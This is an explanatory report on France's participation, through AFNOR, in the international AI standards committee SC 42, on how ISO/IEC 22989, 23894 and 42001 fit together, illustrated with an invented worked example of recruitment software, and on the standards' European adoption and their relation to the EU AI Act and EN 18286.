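# AFNOR, ISO/IEC SC 42 and the ISO/IEC 42001 standard for managing AI

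## How does France take part in writing international AI standards?

France's national standards body, the Association française de normalisation (AFNOR), holds the French seat on the committee ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. In this committee, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly write standards for artificial intelligence. One of these, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023 and covers how an organization should manage the AI it develops or uses. AFNOR publishes the committee's work as French standards, and AFNOR Certification, a company in the same group, audits organizations against ISO/IEC 42001.

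A standard is a document of rules, recommendations or good practice that interested parties have agreed on by consensus. Standards are normally voluntary, but French ministers can make one compulsory by order under article 17 of the *Décret no 2009-697 du 16 juin 2009 relatif à la normalisation*, in the Journal officiel de la République française (2009).

Standards can set requirements, which an organization must meet before it can claim to conform, or give guidance, which it may adapt or ignore. ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements, so an outside auditor can check an organization against it. Certification is an independent body's written statement that the organization meets those requirements. Accreditation is formal recognition that the certification body is competent and impartial. In France, Cofrac grants accreditation.

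### AFNOR and SC 42

AFNOR was founded in 1926, according to an online profile titled *AFNOR*. In 2014 it merged with the Union technique de l'électricité and took over the French seats at the IEC and its European counterpart, CENELEC. *Définir un cadre de confiance pour l'IA* (Fauroux, 2025) reports that the group has 1,500 members and 1,200 staff worldwide.

AFNOR is an association, not a ministry, but the state has some control over it. The 2009 decree gives AFNOR the mission of steering French standards work and representing France abroad. A government commissioner has eight working days to oppose a board decision that would compromise this mission. AFNOR must also keep separate accounts for its public mission and its other activities.

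ISO and the IEC set up SC 42 in 2017, and it first met in Beijing in April 2018. The American National Standards Institute runs the secretariat. Wael William Diab, also from the United States, has chaired the committee from the start, and ISO lists his term as running to the end of 2027. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), the committee had 49 participating members, 26 observers, 40 publications and 61 projects under way in September 2025. More than 800 experts work on the projects. Five working groups cover foundations, data, trustworthiness, use cases and computational methods, and six joint groups work with other committees on subjects such as testing and health.

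### From a French expert to a French vote

A French company that wants to change a draft SC 42 standard goes through AFNOR, because the members of SC 42 are national bodies. The company's expert joins the national mirror committee (*commission de normalisation*), which decides France's comments and votes on a subject. Under the 2009 decree, any interested party may join these committees. Specialized bureaus run some of them, such as those for rail and aeronautics, while AFNOR runs those whose subject spans many industries, as AI does.

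The committee's members read the draft, propose changes and look for a position they can all accept. The decree requires consensus but sets no voting threshold. France can send SC 42 only one position, so a disagreement between, say, a large supplier and a consumer association has to end in a single answer or an abstention.

AFNOR then sends experts to the working group that is drafting the text. The 2017 edition of its rulebook, *Règles pour la normalisation*, had a section on how to appoint French participants in international groups and what their duties are. In the working group, experts from all countries go through the national comments and settle the wording. A country that sends nobody has only its written comments to persuade the others. For points that don't come up in the meeting, SC 42 asked in April 2024 that national bodies get at least four weeks to respond (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC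 42, *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary*, 2024).

Formal votes take place at fixed stages. A new project usually starts with an eight- or twelve-week ballot on a proposal, which includes a form and a draft outline. If the members approve it, experts write a committee draft, then a draft international standard, and sometimes a final draft before publication. France has one vote in each ballot, like every other participating member.

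The timetable for ISO/IEC 38507, a standard on the governance of AI, illustrates how long a standard can take to develop. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), SC 42 planned the committee draft for April 2020, the draft international standard for November 2020, the final draft for August 2021 and publication for November 2021. The standard came out in 2022.

Consensus at this level does not require unanimity. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) include a decision to ballot a project on the quality of generative AI output, although Australia, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States objected. An objection from one country therefore puts its disagreement on record but is unlikely to stop a decision.

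### The state programme behind the French effort

The French government funds a set of "Grands Défis" (grand challenges) meant to produce breakthrough innovations. One of them aims to make AI systems secure, reliable and certifiable. The government's investment secretariat runs it, with money from a long-term investment programme and from the France Relance recovery plan. As AFNOR and Hub France IA's *Plateforme de normalisation de l'IA* explains, a consortium named Confiance.ai builds the tools and methods, while AFNOR has charge of the standards. (Hub France IA is an association of French AI companies and users.)

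AFNOR's mandate is explicitly to serve French interests. It must write a strategy and an operational roadmap, promote the standards that matter to France, and involve small firms, start-ups and researchers in the work so that the resulting standards suit French players.

The date of the roadmap is uncertain. AFNOR and Hub France IA give March 2021, but this looks like a mistake, because they also write that the roadmap's priorities serve the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission did not propose until 21 April 2021. The other reported date, spring 2022, fits better.

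In October 2022 AFNOR and Hub France IA, with support from the start-up association France Digitale, launched a 16-month project to make the French AI sector aware of standards and eventually to recruit people to write them. Nine online sessions between October 2022 and April 2023 drew 251 attendances, with 10 to 46 people at each. This total counts people again for each session they attended, so the number of individuals was probably well below 251. The two organizations don't count how many people they recruited, so it is hard to tell whether the project met its final aim.

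AFNOR and Hub France IA judged that participating organizations that use AI systems knew too little about regulation and nothing about standards. They rated AI suppliers higher, with a high mark for awareness of bias and mostly medium marks elsewhere. They based these ratings on discussions and on notes from a shared online board, so the ratings are less reliable than survey results would be. They also argue that users are at the end of the chain and have no real need to study standards for designing systems. But the participants had chosen to attend sessions on AI standards, so it seems unlikely that the average French company knew more.

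### What France has to show for it

France hosted SC 42's fourteenth plenary in Versailles from 7 to 11 October 2024. The resolutions from that week list who holds posts and which countries objected or abstained, so they can serve as a rough test of French influence.

Lauriane Aufrant is one of the two convenors of the joint group on natural language processing, meaning software that analyses or generates human language. Among other things, the group is writing a standard on how to evaluate such systems. Convenors run the meetings and steer the group towards agreement. This gives them some influence over the agenda and pace, but no extra vote. Hers is the only French name in the list of officers that ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 published in September 2025.

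Arnault Ioualalen has the longer record. In October 2018 SC 42 confirmed him as editor of the first part of ISO/IEC 24029, a series on the robustness of neural networks, meaning whether a network keeps performing properly when its inputs vary. He then edited the second part, on formal methods, which use mathematical proof to establish how a network will behave. The committee later backed him as editor of a preliminary fifth part and, six months after that, reappointed him in Versailles for the third part, on statistical methods. An editor turns the group's decisions into text. His work is the clearest case of French influence in SC 42, though it involves only one person and one series.

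France's voting record is less impressive. Resolution 353 registered a technical report (a descriptive document without requirements) on data profiles for analytics and machine learning. Only France objected. The resolutions give no reason, and the objection did not stop the work. Eleven months later, the committee's business plan listed an overview of data profiles among its new areas of work. Resolution 351 launched a ballot on a framework for describing machine learning models. The United Kingdom and the United States objected, while France and six other countries abstained. The business plan also lists model description as new work.

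The table compares France with other countries. It shows the number of officer posts in the 2025 business plan, and the numbers of editor posts that SC 42 renewed and objections and abstentions it recorded in Versailles.

| Country | Officer posts, September 2025 | Editor posts renewed, October 2024 | Objections in Versailles | Abstentions in Versailles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
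| Ireland | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Japan | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| China | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| France | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Germany | 0 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

By these figures, France is a modest participant. Ireland, with less than a tenth of France's population, provides the convenors of two of the five working groups, those on foundations and trustworthiness. Germany has no officers on the list but edits four projects, while France edits one. I would not give the objections much weight, because a country that objects often may simply be losing often, and countries vote on the texts themselves outside the plenaries. In Seoul in April 2024, France neither objected nor abstained on anything.

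The published lists do not show a French lead on the three standards that matter most for AI management. Wei Wei of Germany edited ISO/IEC 22989, on concepts and terminology, and Peter Deussen, also of Germany, edited ISO/IEC 23894, on risk management. SC 42 developed ISO/IEC 42001 in its working group on foundations, which Paul Cotton of Canada convened from its creation until the end of 2024. French experts may well have changed clauses in all three, but ISO opens the committee's working documents only to account holders, so the public might not be able to see a successful French comment.

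SC 42 has an American secretariat, and none of its five main working groups has a French convenor. Yet the *Stratégie française de normalisation 2025-2030* lists artificial intelligence among the major fields that France "pilote" (steers), a claim that SC 42's record does not support. AFNOR drew up the strategy with its partners in the CCPN, the body that coordinates French standards policy. The strategy has a better case for standards in general. It ranks France fourth in the world by number of committee secretariats and notes that the country has a permanent place on ISO's Council and its technical management board.

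The strategy's pages on AI mostly describe plans. They say France will take an active part in SC 42 and in JTC 21, the European committee on AI standards, and will work to bring European ethical principles into international texts. The CCPN's members give no example of an AI standard that France has already changed. Their most specific promise is that France will take the lead in bringing sustainability goals into AI standards, but it is starting behind others. SC 42 published a technical report on the environmental sustainability of AI in July 2025. Its editor, Harm Ellens of Australia, is also co-convenor of the joint advisory group on the subject.

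French influence may be greater in Europe than in SC 42. AFNOR and Hub France IA mention French-led work on the characteristics of trustworthy AI and on a catalogue of risks, but that work belongs to the European committee, JTC 21.

### The cost of taking part and of buying standards

Suppliers at the AFNOR and Hub France IA workshops expected to need standards to comply with the AI Act. They complained about the cost of buying and applying them, which they thought small firms could hardly afford. The organizers added that start-ups and small businesses had not set aside the resources to follow the development of standards, because doing so continuously is expensive.

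AFNOR may ask committee members to share the cost of developing a standard, but many are exempt, so fees are a weaker objection to taking part than they seem. Article 14 of the decree, as published in the Journal officiel de la République française in 2009, exempts firms with fewer than 250 employees, provided they do not depend for more than 25% on a larger group. It also exempts consumer associations, approved environmental groups, representative trade unions, public teaching and research institutions, and ministries. Larger companies are therefore the main ones that pay. In an undated brochure, AFNOR justifies the charge by saying that members get advice on their standards strategy and guidance through the French and international systems in return.

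The time commitment is harder to waive. AFNOR estimates that writing a standard takes one person one day a month for 18 months. SC 42 has given several of its projects 36 months, which would take 36 working days each at the same pace. It has 61 open projects, and a company of twenty people can follow one or two at best. AFNOR counters that companies taking part in standards work show 20% more revenue growth. This is a correlation, and firms that are already growing fast may be the ones with staff to spare.

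Before AFNOR approves a French standard, it must put the draft online free of charge for at least fifteen days so that anyone concerned can comment, including small companies that did not help write it. Small Business Standards, which represents small European firms in standards work, has liaison status with SC 42. This gives it access to the committee's documents but not a vote.

The stronger complaint is about the price of the finished documents. EUROGIP's *Decree aims to improve the efficiency of the French standardisation system* (2021) reports that French law lets anyone read a compulsory standard free on AFNOR's website, and that a 2021 reform added the right to download and print it, subject to some intellectual property rights. ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, so neither right applies. SC 42 has made limited progress on this. In 2023 it supported a request to make ISO/IEC 22989 free, and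 in 2024 it approved a proposal for a handbook on ISO/IEC 42001 for small and medium-sized firms.

The recommendations that AFNOR and Hub France IA drew from the workshops include risk catalogues, evaluation guides and trust criteria that start-ups can apply, but they don't address the price of standards. The reason is probably financial, since AFNOR and its partners acknowledge in the *Stratégie française de normalisation 2025-2030* that the French system relies partly on income from selling standards. They call a change in that model inevitable in the coming years and aim to prepare for it by 2030, but they don't propose what should replace the income.

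## What do ISO/IEC 22989, 23894 and 42001 say?

A company that buys ISO/IEC 42001 also needs ISO/IEC 22989 to understand it, because most of the AI terms in 42001 come from 22989. 22989 is also the only normative reference in 42001, meaning a document whose content counts as part of the requirements. ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on managing AI risk, also has 22989 as a normative reference, so "AI system" means the same thing in all three standards.

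The link between 42001 and 23894 is weaker. In the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), a national edition identical to 42001, references to 23894 appear only in notes and in an annex of background information. A company can therefore meet 42001 using another risk management method. Auditors check companies against 42001 alone, because the other two standards contain definitions and advice.

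This example, including its figures, is invented to show how the three standards fit together. A French firm with 60 employees sells software that ranks job applicants. Employers upload CVs, the software scores each one against the vacancy, and a recruiter sees a ranked list. The firm trained its model on past hiring decisions.

### The vocabulary in ISO/IEC 22989

ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology* (2022), defines an AI system as an "engineered system that generates outputs such as content, forecasts ...". A ranking of applicants is a recommendation, so the firm's software qualifies. The definition does not depend on machine learning. The standard also includes expert systems, which apply knowledge supplied by human specialists, so the firm would probably still be selling an AI system if it replaced its trained model with hand-written rules.

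ISO/IEC 22989 sorts the people and organizations involved with an AI system into six roles, and one organization can have several. The firm is an AI producer because it develops the model, and an AI provider because it sells a product that uses it. The employers are AI customers and the applicants are AI subjects. A company that supplies CVs for training would be an AI partner, and the data protection regulator is a relevant authority. Under 42001, the firm has to work out its roles at the start because they can determine which requirements and controls apply to it, and to what extent.

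The life cycle in 22989 has eight stages:

1. inception
2. design and development
3. verification and validation
4. deployment
5. operation and monitoring
6. continuous validation, for systems that keep learning while in use
7. re-evaluation
8. retirement

The firm may define its own stages instead, but it has to manage the software beyond the day of sale.

SC 42 is amending 22989 to cover generative AI. National bodies voted on the draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), between 25 August and 17 November 2025, and the catalogue entry for the European version lists a publication date of March 2027. The draft does not change the definition of an AI system, because that definition already included "content" among the outputs. It adds terms such as foundation model, large language model, prompt, token and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up relevant data before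 it generates an answer. A short new passage describes AI alignment as the effort to keep AI systems' use and results in line with human values and expectations.

These terms may take a while to reach 42001, which cites the 2022 edition of 22989 by date. When a reference is dated, only that edition applies, so on a strict reading SC 42 would have to revise 42001 before they applied there. DIN's *Information technology*, a project page from Germany's standards body, lists a second amendment to 22989 that began in October 2025.

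### The risk guidance in ISO/IEC 23894

ISO 31000 is a standard for managing any kind of risk, from fires to currency losses. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2024), the European edition of 23894, follows ISO 31000's clause structure and adds advice specific to AI. Companies that use it therefore need ISO 31000 as well.

ISO/IEC 23894 adds more to some of ISO 31000's principles than to others. It adds nothing to the principles that risk management should be integrated, structured and customized. For the principle that risk management should be inclusive, it recommends talking to varied groups inside and outside the organization, because AI can affect many people and bring in new stakeholders. For the firm, the new stakeholders are applicants, who neither bought the software nor chose to use it.

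The process starts with scope, context and criteria. The firm decides which product it is assessing, which laws and clients matter, and how much risk it will accept. It then assesses risk in three steps:

- Identification: what could happen, and why?
- Analysis: how likely is it, and how serious would it be?
- Evaluation: does the result exceed the firm's criteria?

If it does, the firm chooses a treatment, such as removing the cause or making the event less likely, and writes a plan. Afterwards it monitors whether the treatment works. It keeps records and consults the people concerned throughout.

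The annexes of ISO/IEC 23894 are probably the most useful part for a small firm, because they list common objectives and sources of AI risk and map the risk management process onto an AI system's life cycle. ISO/IEC 42001 covers objectives and risk sources more briefly, listing 11 possible objectives, including fairness and privacy, and seven sources of risk, including poor training data.

In ISO 31000, a risk can be a good or bad deviation from what an organization expects, whereas some safety standards use the word only for harm. SC 42 warns in ISO/IEC 23894 that this difference often causes confusion.

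### Clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC 42001

The requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 are in clauses 4 to 10. The standard shares its clause numbers and much of its wording with ISO's other management system standards, such as ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security. A company that already follows one of these can reuse its procedures for documents, audits and reviews. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) describes the structure as a Plan-Do-Check-Act cycle, in which an organization plans its work, does it, checks the results and corrects what went wrong.

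Clause 4 covers context. The firm identifies the issues that affect its AI work, its own roles, and the needs of clients, applicants and regulators. It also has to decide whether climate change is relevant. It then writes down the scope of its management system. The requirements apply only within that scope, so the firm could cover the ranking software and leave out a chatbot on its website.

Clause 5, on leadership, requires top management to adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The policy must include commitments to meet applicable requirements and keep improving the management system. In a firm of 60 people, the chief executive might sign the policy and ask the head of product to report on how the management system is working.

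Clause 6, on planning, covers the risk work described below. It also requires the firm to set AI objectives, which must be measurable if practicable. For each one, the firm decides what it will do, what resources it will need, who is responsible, when the work will be finished and how to evaluate the result.

Clause 7, on support, covers resources, competence, awareness, communication and documents. Employees and contractors who work under the firm's control have to know the AI policy. ISO has registered a project for guidance on implementing 42001, including the skills professionals need, but the project is at an early stage.

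Clause 8 is about operation. The firm carries out the assessments and treatments it planned under clause 6. It repeats the assessments at planned intervals and when it proposes a significant change, such as a new model. It also has to control relevant products and services it buys.

Clause 9 requires the firm to monitor performance, run internal audits, and have top management review the whole system. Internal auditors must be impartial, so developers should not audit their own model. A small firm can hire an outside auditor.

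Clause 10 covers improvement. When the firm breaks a requirement, it corrects the problem, looks for the cause, checks whether the same thing could happen elsewhere and reviews whether the fix worked.

### Scoring and treating one bias risk

The firm would do well to start with the AI system impact assessment in clause 6.1.4. This comes last in the text, but the firm has to consider its results in the risk assessment. The impact assessment covers how deploying the system, using it as intended and misusing it in foreseeable ways could affect individuals, groups and societies outside the firm. For example, a recruiter might reject everyone in the bottom half of the list without opening their CVs. Dhiman describes the assessment as necessary where a system could have a high impact. Clause 6.1.4 contains no such threshold, though the guidance in Annex B lets an organization define when an assessment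 is needed.

The AI risk assessment in clause 6.1.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 starts from the firm's objectives, one of which is fairness. The firm identifies what could help it achieve them or prevent it from doing so, and considers the consequences for itself, individuals and societies. It estimates the likelihood of each risk where it can, assigns the risk a level and compares that level with its criteria. The standard prescribes no scale or formula, but repeated assessments must give consistent, valid and comparable results.

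Suppose few of the successful applicants in the training data had taken career breaks. Women take breaks more often, so the software may rank them below equally qualified men. The firm tests it on 1,000 men and 1,000 women with matching qualifications. The software puts 300 of the men and 210 of the women in the top band, a ratio of 210/300 = 0.70, which is below the firm's own minimum of 0.90.

The firm scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. It gives this risk a 4 on both, so the score is 16. It will not release a product with any risk that scores 12 or above.

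Clause 6.1.3 covers AI risk treatment, in which the firm decides what to do about the risk it has scored. The firm removes career breaks from the model's inputs, adds more varied training data and makes the test compulsory before every release. In a new test, 276 women and 300 men reach the top band, a ratio of 0.92, so the firm lowers the likelihood to 2. Severity stays at 4, because an applicant who unfairly misses out on a job loses as much as before. The score is now 8, and the designated managers must approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risk.

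### Annex A and the statement of applicability

Annex A of 42001 lists 38 controls under nine headings:

| Heading | Controls |
| --- | --- |
| Policies | 3 |
| Internal organization | 2 |
| Resources | 5 |
| Impact assessment | 4 |
| AI system life cycle | 9 |
| Data | 5 |
| Information for interested parties | 4 |
| Use of AI systems | 3 |
| Third parties and customers | 3 |

There are ten control objectives, two under the life cycle heading and one under each of the others. Dhiman counts nine, one per heading. Most controls are a single sentence, and Annex B has 25 pages on how to implement them.

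An organization does not have to use all the controls in Annex A. It determines which controls it needs to address its risks, then compares them with Annex A to check that it has missed nothing necessary. It can also design its own controls. It records the result in the statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion or exclusion. It can exclude a control because the risk assessment shows no need for it, or because no external requirement makes it necessary.

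Part of the firm's statement might look like this:

| Control | Decision | Justification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A.5.4 Impact on individuals | Included | Rankings affect applicants' chances of getting a job |
| A.6.2.4 Verification and validation | Included | The firm needs to test the ratio before each release |
| A.6.2.6 Operation and monitoring | Included | Applicants differ between clients and over time |
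| A.7.4 Data quality | Included | Gaps in the training data caused the bias |
| A.8.3 External reporting | Included | Applicants need a way to report unfair rankings |
| A.9.2 Processes for responsible use | Excluded | The scope covers development and sale, and the firm does not use the software itself |
| Annual review by an outside statistician | Added by the firm | Nobody outside the development team has the skills |

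An auditor could reject the exclusion of A.9.2 if the firm's own recruiters used the software. Some exclusions would achieve nothing. For example, the firm could exclude A.5.2, which covers the impact assessment process, but clause 6.1.4 requires that process anyway.

None of the 38 controls in Annex A mentions human oversight, although Dhiman's comparison of AI frameworks refers to oversight controls there. The Annex B guidance does cover it, suggesting, for example, human reviewers with authority to override the system. But an organization can ignore this guidance without justifying the decision in its statement of applicability. For software that ranks applicants, a recruiter who reads the CVs and can overrule the ranking may be the most important safeguard, so the firm would do well to add this as a control of its own.

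### The records an auditor would ask for

Much of the evidence for 42001 is on paper. In the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, the clauses call for these records, among others:

- the scope of the management system (4.3) and the AI policy (5.2)
- the risk assessment method (6.1.2) and the results of every assessment (8.2), including the scores of 16 and 8
- the risk treatment process and its results (6.1.3 and 8.3), where an auditor would look for the managers' approval
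- the statement of applicability (6.1.3)
- the results of each impact assessment (6.1.4 and 8.4)
- the AI objectives (6.2) and evidence that staff are competent (7.2)
- monitoring results (9.1), internal audit results (9.2) and management reviews (9.3)
- a description of each nonconformity, what the firm did about it and whether that worked (10.2)

The controls the firm chose produce further records, such as test plans and data quality requirements. If the firm includes control A.6.2.8, it also has to keep event logs, at least while the software is in use. According to a note in clause 7.5, the amount of documentation can vary with an organization's size, but small firms are not exempt.

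An auditor might start with the score of 16, find control A.6.2.4 in the statement of applicability and ask for the test report on the latest release. If the firm had released the software before testing it, the auditor could record a nonconformity. If the report were on time and showed a ratio of 0.92, the auditor would compare this with the firm's criterion of 0.90 and move on.

### Does ISO/IEC 42001 test the process or the product?

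The main criticism of 42001 is that it sets no minimum accuracy, maximum error rate or limit on bias for any AI system. The firm chose the 0.90 threshold itself, and if it had chosen 0.65, the original software, with its ratio of 0.70, would have passed. As Dhiman puts it, the standard governs an organization's processes and leaves context, contracts or the law to define what counts as high or unacceptable risk.

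The guidance on performance illustrates this. It uses the example of the F1 score, which combines precision (here, the share of shortlisted applicants who are qualified) and recall (the share of qualified applicants who make the shortlist):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.6, the firm's software has an F1 score of about 0.69. The organization decides whether F1 is the right measure and what score its system should reach. The software would meet a target of 0.65 but not one of 0.75. Its F1 score could also be good for applicants overall but poor for women.

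The guidance limits this freedom a little. It recommends basing acceptable values on, for example, expert advice and what interested parties expect compared with existing practice without AI. An auditor could ask the firm how it arrived at 0.65. But existing practice is a poor benchmark here, because the bias came from recruiters' past decisions. When a system misses its targets, one option in the guidance is to reconsider the performance requirements, so a firm could lower its target, document the reason and still have an orderly process.

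The reply is that SC 42 wrote 42001 for organizations of any size and type. The standard's examples of sectors include health, defence, transport, finance, employment and energy. No single error rate would make sense for both a tool that ranks CVs and one that reads X-rays. Even within recruitment, a fair ratio depends on the job, the applicants and the local law. A note in clause 6.1.1 leaves each organization to adopt a view of risk that suits its context.

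This is a good argument against a universal number, but not for letting organizations keep their own numbers private. Under 42001, the firm makes its controls available to interested parties "as appropriate" and can share the results of its impact assessment "where appropriate". The firm largely decides what is appropriate, so an applicant may never learn that the threshold was 0.65. SC 42 could have required organizations to disclose their main performance criteria and test results without setting a universal threshold.

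The process still has some value for the people affected. It makes the firm look for bias, write down what it found and name someone who accepted the remaining risk. A client, regulator or court that obtains these records can judge whether 0.65 was defensible. An employer choosing between suppliers should therefore ask for the statement of applicability, the thresholds and the latest test results. Conformity with 42001 alone does not reveal any of these or show that the software meets the EU's AI Act, which treats employment as a high-risk area.

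## How did they become European and French standards, and what legal force do they have?

All three standards now have European editions, but following them gives a company no special legal standing under the EU's AI Act. The European edition of ISO/IEC 42001 came last, on 18 March 2026, more than two years after ISO and the IEC published the standard. Europe's standards bodies adopted the international text, which remains voluntary. They wrote a separate standard, EN 18286, for the AI Act, and it has had legal effect since October 2026.

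### The route from SC 42 to a French standard

CEN writes European standards for most subjects, and CENELEC writes those for electrical ones. Their members are national bodies such as AFNOR. In 2021 the two organizations set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, with a Danish secretariat. Its remit, reproduced in iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*, is to write European AI standards and to consider adopting those of SC 42. *Bridging legislation and innovation*, by Amirifar and Collot, who work for CEN and CENELEC, explains that JTC 21 adopts international texts to keep European and international standards as close as possible.

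An international standard becomes a French one in four steps:

1. JTC 21 proposes the international text as a European standard.
2. The national bodies hold a public enquiry, in which anyone in a member country can comment, and vote on the text. A second, formal vote may follow.
3. If the vote is positive, CEN and CENELEC publish the text as an EN.
4. Each national body issues the EN unchanged as a national standard and withdraws any national standard that conflicts with it.

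AFNOR has to carry out the fourth step even if France voted against the text. But large countries' votes count for more in CEN and CENELEC, so France has more weight there than in SC 42.

Two agreements let the European and international bodies share this work. Under the Vienna Agreement of 1991, ISO and CEN can choose one of them to lead a project, and both then vote on the same draft. CEN can also adopt a published ISO standard. The Frankfurt Agreement of 2016 does much the same for the IEC and CENELEC. It also gives the IEC the first chance to take on new electrical projects that CENELEC is considering, and lets CENELEC offer its own standards to the IEC.

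SC 42 and JTC 21 are using the parallel route for ISO/IEC 24970, a standard on AI system logging, with SC 42 in the lead. JTC 21 instead adopted ISO/IEC 42001 after it had been published as an international standard. The table shows how long each of the three standards took.

| Standard | ISO/IEC edition | European edition (EN) | French edition (NF EN) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22989, terminology | July 2022 | 28 June 2023 | Date unconfirmed |
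| 23894, risk management | February 2023 | Early 2024 | 2024, under the index NF Z77-104 |
| 42001, management system | December 2023 | 18 March 2026 | Date unconfirmed |

The European dates for 22989 and 42001 come from the catalogue entries for CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 22989:2023* (2023) and *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's catalogue page for *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* is out of date. It still lists 42001 as unpublished, although the British, Dutch, Irish, Spanish and Swedish standards bodies all have national editions. In France, AFNOR has published 23894 as *NF EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024). It has the same duty to issue 22989 and 42001, so a French buyer should ask it for the NF EN edition of 42001 by name.

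Adoption can make a standard cheaper. Estonia's standards body, EVS (2026), sells its edition of 42001 for €32.24 including tax and offers online access from €2.48. National editions of an EN share the same content, so a small French firm that only wants to read the requirements can buy the cheapest one. ISO/IEC (2022) list the original edition of the terminology standard as free.

### Why did ISO/IEC 42001 take 27 months?

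JTC 21 took about a year to adopt each of the other two standards. 42001 took longer, and most of the delay came before the enquiry opened. The enquiry ran for twelve weeks, from 20 November 2025 to 12 February 2026, and the EN followed five weeks later.

The December 2025 edition of *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, a newsletter on JTC 21's work from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), reports the enquiry but gives no reason for the wait. It also reports the European Commission's view that a shortage of technical expertise largely explains the delays to the standards for the AI Act. That shortage can explain only part of the wait for 42001, since adopting a finished text takes far less expert time than writing a new one.

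The November 2025 edition of ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* reports that the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC decided on 30 September 2025 to postpone new proposals not directly linked to the Commission's request for AI Act standards. By then 42001 had been out for 21 months, and its enquiry opened seven weeks later anyway, so the decision explains little of the wait for European adoption.

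I suspect adopting 42001 was not urgent. European companies could already buy the ISO edition and be certified against it. JTC 21 also knew that 42001 would not satisfy the AI Act, so adopting it would not have helped finish the Act's own standards.

### When does a standard give a presumption of conformity?

An EN number means that the European standards bodies have approved a text, but not that following it is a way to comply with EU law. For that, the text must be a harmonised standard, which the Commission requests and then cites in the EU's Official Journal. According to *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026), the legal effect comes from the citation, not from the standard itself.

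The citation gives companies that follow the harmonised standard a presumption of conformity, which in practice shifts the burden of proof. They can refer to the standard instead of justifying their own method to the authorities point by point, and an authority that disagrees has to show why the system still breaks the law. The presumption covers only the legal requirements that the standard addresses, and a company that follows it can still be in breach.

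The Commission checks these standards more closely than ones like 42001. In May 2023 it requested standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, cybersecurity and quality management. Each standard needs an Annex Z, which matches its clauses to articles of the Act, and consultants appointed by the Commission examine the match. In late 2025 the Commission found that the draft cybersecurity standard did not meet the conditions for citation, and the drafting team had to rework the whole draft.

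In the Estonian catalogue, the "Directives or regulations" field reads "None" for 42001 and 22989, but lists the AI Act for EN 18286 (EVS, 2026).

EN 18286 is the first of the requested standards to complete the whole process. The draft went to enquiry on 30 October 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Standardisation of the AI Act*, a copy of a Commission web page. CEN and CENELEC approved the standard in June 2026 and published it in July. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) called it a harmonised standard, but it did not yet give companies a presumption of conformity. The Official Journal cited it on 14 October 2026, in Implementing Decision 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

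It is less clear which articles the presumption covers. The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* says it covers Articles 9 to 15, which set requirements for the AI system, but EN 18286 was written for Article 17, which sets an obligation for the provider. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "digital omnibus" that amended the AI Act, mentions a presumption for both kinds of article. This suggests that the presumption can extend to Article 17, but the passage is about standards that the Commission has yet to request. A provider that plans to rely on EN 18286 should check which articles the implementing decision names.

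### ISO/IEC 42001 beside Article 17 and EN 18286

Article 17 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a written quality management system. It lists 13 things the system must include, such as:

- a strategy for complying with the Act, including how the provider will handle changes to the AI system
- procedures for testing before, during and after development
- data management
- risk management under Article 9
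- monitoring of the AI system after sale
- reporting of serious incidents
- communication with authorities and customers

Much of this will look familiar to a company that uses 42001. The differences are in what these activities are for.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | Article 17 and EN 18286 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who it is for | Any organization that provides or uses AI | Mainly providers of high-risk AI systems |
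| Whose risks count | The organization's, with effects on people taken into account | Those of the people affected: their health, safety and fundamental rights |
| What is assessed | The organization's management system, within a scope it chooses | A quality system that must cover each high-risk AI system |
| What can be left out | Any control the organization can justify excluding | None of the 13 elements, though small firms can apply them more simply |
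| What the provider must prove | That the management system meets the standard | That its processes keep each AI system in line with the Act |

For the firm that sells software for ranking job applicants, unfair ranking counts as a risk under 42001 because fairness is one of the firm's own objectives. The Act starts from the applicants' right not to be discriminated against, whether or not the firm has made fairness an objective.

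The firm could leave a second recruitment product outside the scope of its 42001 system, but if the product was high-risk, the firm's Article 17 system would have to cover it. Each high-risk product also needs its own technical documentation, conformity assessment and declaration that it complies with the Act.

The provider of recruitment software carries out this assessment itself, without an outside body. EN 18286 may therefore matter most after the product is on the market, when an authority asks the provider to justify its work.

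Like 42001, the Act sets no numerical limit on bias, so the firm would have to defend its figure of 0.90 under either. Bisconti and Galisai want general standards to define the methods and sector standards to set the numbers. Recruitment would then need its own standard in addition to EN 18286.

#### How much of the work does ISO/IEC 42001 do?

In 2023 the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, analysed the international standards and found that 42001 and two related standards do not directly address the AI Act's specific requirements, as Pötsch (2024) reports in *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act*. The analysis predates the Act's final text, but JTC 21 reached the same view. According to ETUC, 42001 "does not cover all quality management requirements of the AI Act", and EN 18286 is meant to fill the gap.

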